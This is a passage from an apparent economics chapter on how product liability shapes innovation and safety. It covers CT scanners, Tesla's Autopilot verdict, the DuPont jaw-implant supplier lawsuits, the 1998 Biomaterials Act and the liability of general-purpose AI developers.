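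The figures on demand fit this account. High-radiation procedures on patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging. Hospitals and clinics also became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT system than a chest X-ray system, and the CT scanners they bought were safer.

The manufacturers did all this even though they had not lost in court. Galasso and Luo recount in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that the hospitals had set the machines wrongly and the courts cleared the manufacturers. Demand for safety can therefore rise without producer liability. But hospitals and doctors could still be liable for overdoses, Congress held a hearing, and the FDA sent the industry a list of suggested improvements. The study cannot separate users' fear of harming patients from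 their fear of being sued for it.

Demand for safer technology also depended on publicity about the risks. In a 2002 survey, only 9 percent of emergency doctors believed that CT scans raised a patient's lifetime risk of cancer, and people will not pay to reduce a risk they do not know about. Galasso and Luo recommend systems for reporting and assessing new hazards from AI, citing those for medical devices and air travel as examples.

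### Copying and sharing safety features

A manufacturer that spends money on making a product safer has to earn it back, usually by charging more. Patents and other intellectual property rights make this easier. Galasso and Luo argue that manufacturers have less reason to invent a safety feature if rivals can copy it freely.

The argument assumes that buyers can tell which products are safer. If they cannot, one firm's accident may frighten them away from the whole category, and a large firm may do better by giving its safety features to its rivals. For example, suppose an accident would cost an industry $100 million in profits, and a feature costing $10 million would prevent it if every firm used it. A firm that earns 40 percent of the industry's profits would save $40 million by developing the feature and giving it away, while a firm with a 2 percent share would not develop it because it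 would save only $2 million, less than the feature costs.

The CT industry behaved somewhat like this. Its trade association made dose checks and alarms common standards, and firms that had no part in the accidents also invested in safety. According to the final version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, published in *Management Science*, large and small firms increased their patenting similarly, but large firms introduced more new products and did more with the radical technology. A safety scare may therefore strengthen the firms that already dominate a market.

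Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, point out that safety features differ both in what customers will pay for them and in how well they protect the firm from lawsuits. For example, a hospital can see a dose display before it buys a scanner. An internal record that would help the manufacturer in court may be worth nothing to the hospital, so the manufacturer will add it only if it expects to be sued.

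### Dividing liability between producers and users of AI

As AI leaves users less room to take precautions, liability should shift towards producers, most strongly where producers are better placed to control the risk. A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars can collect data from all of them and warn of a hazard immediately. If it notices that people keep misusing a feature, redesigning the feature may be cheaper than correcting each user.

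Many systems will need human supervision during the transition to full automation. Drivers find it hard to stay alert when the car does most of the driving, and surgeons may not train enough with a robot or prepare for it to fail. Producers often cannot watch each user, so Galasso and Luo want users to remain liable where their own precautions matter. If the danger to other people is high enough, they would also consider requiring a special licence to operate a self-driving car or a minimum number of training sessions for surgeons. Compulsory training would also affect design, because buyers would prefer robots that are easier to learn.

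User liability is less effective at preventing accidents caused by inattention. The threat of damages can persuade a surgeon to take a training course, but it may not keep a driver alert through an hour of watching a car steer itself. In that case, liability is useful mainly because it makes drivers want a car that handles their lapses safely.

Guerra and colleagues call their rule manufacturer residual liability, because the manufacturer pays for the accidents that remain when operators and victims have been careful, even if the robot had no defect. To see what this does for research, let r now stand for the manufacturer's spending on research, and suppose that careful use still leads to expected accident costs of A/r. The manufacturer then minimises

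r + A/r

which gives r = √A. If A is 100, it spends 10 on research and expects to pay 10 in damages. Spending 5 or 20 would raise the total from 20 to 25. Since the manufacturer bears all the remaining harm, its cheapest choice is also the best one for society.

One disadvantage is that careful operators pay nothing for the accidents that remain, so they use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge by the mile or by the operation. Manufacturers would also want to record how people use the robots, because they would not be liable if they could prove that an operator was negligent.

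Under the proposal by Guerra and colleagues, operators' liability would create almost no demand for safer robots. They argue that operators would not pay extra for safety, because they can avoid liability just by being careful. Safer robots would outsell others because they were cheaper, as their price would include less for future damages. But malpractice law also holds doctors liable only for negligence, and the damage-cap study suggests that doctors still value protection against claims. Courts make mistakes, and even a failed claim takes up a doctor's time and harms their reputation. Robot operators would probably pay something for safety too.

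A more serious problem is that the manufacturer owes nothing under this rule if the operator was negligent. This never happens in the theory because operators are always careful. But drivers would often be negligent with a system that lulls them into inattention, and the rule would give the manufacturer little reason to design against this. Ordinary product liability could provide that incentive if a court treated the design as defective.

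### How juries divide fault

A jury considered that situation after a crash in Florida. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

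In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026.

The percentage of fault is a poor guide to what the producer pays, because punitive damages made Tesla's bill almost six times as large as the compensation alone. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) mainly disputes the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury itself held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the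 punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

A coalition of business groups objected that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the car industry, according to the summary in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Parchomovsky and Stein worried that courts protect whoever follows custom. A duty to go beyond custom would instead make it more expensive to keep selling the old design. It would encourage safety features that no competitor has yet, but make it harder for manufacturers to know in advance what the law requires.

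Jurors may also blame the AI, which cannot pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. They divided it again after learning that the law does not allow an AI to bear fault.

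In the first round, 36 percent of participants put some blame on the AI in at least one case. When the AI was no longer included, its share of the blame did not always go to the company. One participant had assigned 10 percent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, this participant lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the author's to 25 and the editor's to 45.

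In 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, participants shifted some of its share of the blame to the user or the victim. Many of these participants had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Without those cases, the figure is 27 percent, which amounts to 26 judgments in an experiment that collected nearly 400. The participants also worked alone and online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain.

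Shifting blame from the producer to users gives users more reason to demand safer systems, and that demand restores some of the producer's lost incentive to develop them. If the blame shifts to victims instead, they receive less compensation, and neither the producer nor the user pays for that part of the harm.

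## Liability of the supplier: how it reaches the firms that buy

When a producer has no money to compensate victims, they may sue a company that supplied it, especially a large one. Galasso and Luo's study of such a case in medical implants is their clearest evidence that liability can reduce innovation.

### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The FDA approved its product in 1983, and oral surgeons thought highly of it. Several years later they noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits.

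Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Galasso and Luo report that 1,605 implant recipients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. Each device contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. American common law generally protects a supplier if its material is not itself defective and it had no part in designing the final product. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company over $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

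Silicone suppliers, including General Electric, faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. For decades, chemical companies had sold materials to implant makers with a warning that the makers were responsible for safety. But in 1992, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told its customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year. It blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers.

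In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the other suppliers required customers to cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove they had enough insurance or assets to do so. Pacemakers, heart valves and sutures used the same kinds of material, so the shortage spread far beyond the products that had failed. The president of one device company asked Congress in 1994 how she could spare materials for research when surgeons needed them to save lives.

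### Why a supplier leaves

In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier can sell a new material in a risky market, A, and in other markets that are together θ times as large. The device makers in A differ in how much they would gain from the material after paying their own development costs. Their gains range evenly from 0 to 1, so at a price p a share 1 − p of them buy. Each unit sold in A also brings the supplier an expected loss of l from lawsuits. The material costs nothing to produce, so the supplier's profit in A is

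(p − l)·(1 − p)

The best price is p = (1 + l)/2. The other markets bring in θ/4 regardless of what happens in A. If θ is 9, the results are:

| l | Price in A | Share of device makers that buy | Supplier's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.31 |
| Above 1 | No sales | 0 | 2.25 |

When l is above 1, even the device maker willing to pay the most would not offer enough to cover the supplier's expected loss, so the supplier leaves A. It gives up only a tenth of its profit, but innovation in A stops. The supplier's own incentive to do research falls only slightly. The highest cost at which it would develop the new material drops from 2.5 without liability to 2.25 after it leaves A.

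Suppliers may leave even sooner in practice. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that suppliers rarely charged different industries different prices, partly because customers could buy the same material through wholesalers. A supplier that charges everyone the same price cannot raise it for implant makers without losing customers elsewhere. With θ = 9, such a supplier would leave A once l passed about 0.51.

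A device maker could instead promise to pay the supplier's legal costs. But contracts with many small customers cost a lot to write compared with the profit on a few cents of polymer, and the two sides would have to agree on how dangerous the implant was. The promise would also be worthless if the device maker went bankrupt, as Vitek did.

### The fall in implant patents

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. If implants had kept pace with other devices after 1990, each narrow category of implant technology would have averaged 1.54 patents a year. The actual average was 0.56 lower, or 36 percent (about 35 percent in their later Brookings article). The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was four times its 1990 size.

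When Galasso and Luo left out every company that patented both implants and other devices, implant patenting still fell by 0.46 patents a year, so companies moving researchers from implants to other devices explains at most about a sixth of the full decline. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half, although that estimate is less precise. The number of highly cited patents fell too, whereas caps on malpractice damages had not reduced it.

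The decline in implant patenting could also have come from patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Foreign companies that sold in the United States faced the same patients and courts, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. Patenting by American companies fell significantly compared with theirs. This comparison would exaggerate the effect if foreign companies had taken over projects that the Americans dropped, but European patent records show no significant rise in implant patents by non-American applicants. Hospital records show no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures. The shortage of materials is therefore the most likely main cause.

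Galasso and Luo confirm in the abstract of the published version that the shock had no significant effect on polymer patents. Patenting of the affected polymers did not fall even at DuPont, which is to be expected of a supplier with much larger markets elsewhere.

The loss to patients and the industry is much harder to measure. Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the missing devices at $11.9 billion a year for hip and knee replacements, pacemakers and cardiac catheters. They start from the benefit of giving doctors one more device to choose from, which for hip replacements was $8,165 per operation. With 127,000 operations in 1992, each missing hip device meant a loss of about $1 billion a year. They multiply the figure for each type of device by the number missing and adjust for the share of hospitals that would have considered a new one. If that share is 20 percent, the lowest recorded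 for any high-risk device, the total is $4.1 billion.

In their 2019 draft, Galasso and Luo put the loss at $4.1 billion a year at least, but it could be smaller. The calculation relies on the estimate that FDA applications fell by half. If they fell by 36 percent, as patents did, the figure would be about $2.8 billion. It also values the fourth missing hip implant of the year as highly as the first. Some of the missing devices would have injured patients, as Vitek's once-promising jaw implant did, and the calculation does not fully subtract those injuries.

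### The 1998 Act

President Clinton vetoed a broad reform of product liability in 1996. Two years later, Congress passed a narrower law, the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not defective.

The common law already protected suppliers on much the same principles. The Act made that protection cheaper to use, because a supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from a case early instead of defending itself for years. By 2016, suppliers had invoked the Act five times and won each time.

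Implant patenting by American companies began to recover in 2000, and by 2002 it had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. The Act probably helped, but it does not explain the whole recovery, because device makers had also looked for new suppliers and offered them stronger guarantees. Patenting did not then rise above its earlier relative level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than postponed.

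### When the firm at fault cannot pay

A supplier exempt from liability has little reason to ask whether its customers' products are safe. This matters most when the customers cannot afford to pay for the harm they cause. A start-up with $2 million in assets cannot lose more than $2 million, even if its product does $50 million of harm. In the chapter's formula, the start-up's expected liability cost, H, stops rising at that limit, so tougher rules no longer steer its research towards safer technology. A supplier that had to pay the remaining damages could charge a customer with a dangerous product more or refuse to sell to it.

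In 2005, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed the related problem of consumers who injure other people with a product and cannot pay for the harm. In their article for Brookings, Galasso and Luo apply the reasoning to suppliers and the producers that buy from them. If suppliers can tell which producers are dangerous or likely to go bankrupt, they should cover what those producers cannot pay. Suppliers that can't tell may raise prices for everyone or stop selling, so in that case it may be better to hold only the producers liable.

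Suppose, with invented numbers, that two start-ups with no assets need the same component. The first makes a product worth 40 after its other costs, with expected harm of 10. The second makes one worth 60, with expected harm of 80. If the supplier is liable and can tell the start-ups apart, it charges the first 10 and the second 80. Only the first product reaches the market, and society gains 30. If the supplier is exempt, both products reach the market, and society gains 10.

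If the supplier is liable but cannot tell the two start-ups apart, it has to charge each of them 45, the average harm. The safer start-up cannot afford this and drops out. The dangerous one would pay at most 60 for a component that brings the supplier a loss of 80, so the supplier stops selling and society gains nothing. Exempting the supplier is better here, but only because the dangerous product's harm is not too large. If that harm were 100, exemption would leave society 10 worse off than if neither product existed.

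Galasso and Luo therefore want exemptions only for particular suppliers and uses. Polymer makers were good candidates because they sold to a great many industries and could not afford to become experts on implants. By contrast, American courts generally hold retailers and wholesalers liable for defective products, mainly because these sellers can press manufacturers to make safer ones.

### Small firms, insurance and the design of AI products

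The implant makers were vulnerable because they depended on large suppliers with bigger markets elsewhere, because many implant makers were small enough for lawsuits to bankrupt them, and because nobody could predict the risks well enough to insure against them or write good contracts. Galasso and Luo expect similar conditions in AI and robotics. A company that makes sensors or software for many industries might refuse to sell to the makers of surgical robots. The danger is probably smaller in industries such as commercial aviation, where strict federal standards make liability less uncertain.

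Galasso and Luo point out that liability insurance is expensive for small firms and may not exist at first for new kinds of AI product. A robotics start-up could then be unable to give a supplier the kind of proof of insurance that polymer makers demanded.

Large firms can pay for accidents from their own funds and promise to cover their suppliers' costs. They also attract more lawsuits because they can pay, so liability does not always favour them. In the implant study, however, patenting fell less at the six largest device companies than at the rest. Inventors and companies with fewer than five patents accounted for half of the medical device patents in the study, so rules that mainly burden small firms could affect a large part of innovation.

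Liability may also change how firms design and organise production. The chapter suggests that it could encourage modular products, in which each component does a separate job. If a robot's vision system and its arm are separate modules, it is easier to establish which one caused an accident, and each supplier is less likely to be held liable for the other's mistakes. But many AI products need close integration between their parts, and separating those parts for legal reasons could make the products work less well.

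An exemption like the 1998 Act would also discourage suppliers from making finished products themselves, because it covers only suppliers that keep out of their customers' business. Where a supplier's expertise would improve the final product, this could slow innovation or make the product less safe.

### Developers of general-purpose models

Like DuPont, a developer of general-purpose AI models sells the same product to many industries, often to small companies whose plans it does not know in detail. But it has much more control over the risk than DuPont did. The way it trains a model affects how the model responds to a request for medical advice, for instance, and it can change the model after customers have started using it. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also look for dangerous uses and cut off a customer. By Hay and Spier's reasoning, a supplier that can screen its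 customers this way has a weaker claim to exemption.

An exemption copied from the 1998 Act would suit such developers badly, because to qualify they would have to stay out of the design and testing of their customers' products. A polymer maker loses little by staying out, but an AI developer may know better than its customers how its model is likely to fail.

The developer may also earn a large share of its income from risky uses. In the implant model, a supplier that can set separate prices leaves the implant market when l exceeds 1, whatever the size of its other markets. But if θ is 2, leaving costs it a third of its profit instead of a tenth. The steady patenting of polymers is therefore a poor guide to AI, where liability could reduce the developer's research as well as its customers'.

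In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how liability would affect spending on safety. In the model, one developer supplies several competing companies. The companies can pay for safety training for their own uses, while the developer's safety training benefits all of them. Even without liability, the developer has some reason to invest, because customers will pay more for a safer model. It may still invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit.

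Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. Let b stand for the accident costs that more training could reduce, and g for the margin left after the costs of production and of accidents that no training could prevent. New liability adds b_p to the preventable costs and takes a_p out of the margin. Safety investment then depends on

(g − a_p)·(b + b_p)

With invented values of g = 0.5 and b = 0.02, this is 0.010 before the new liability. If b_p is 0.01 and a_p is 0.05, it rises to 0.0135, and investment grows. If a_p is instead 0.2, it falls to 0.009, and investment shrinks because the developer and its customers have less business to protect. Liability therefore encourages safety most when it covers accidents that the developer can prevent.

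In Tsoy's model, a law that only divided existing liability between AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems would not change safety investment. The developer would take on part of the liability and raise its fees to match. But this result holds only if both sides can pay damages and bargain over fees and safety training. If a deployer goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, victims do not receive its share of the damages, so the division matters.

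The model covers everyday failures such as toxic or unqualified advice and excludes catastrophic risks. A catastrophe could cost more than even a large developer owns, so the developer, like the start-up with $2 million, would be unable to pay in full.

If liability drove developers out of risky uses, their customers could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whereas implant makers had no easy substitute for DuPont's polymers. In Tsoy's model, however, companies that use open-weight models generally end up with less total safety training, because no developer invests on behalf of all of them. Innovation in risky uses might then continue, but with less safe models.
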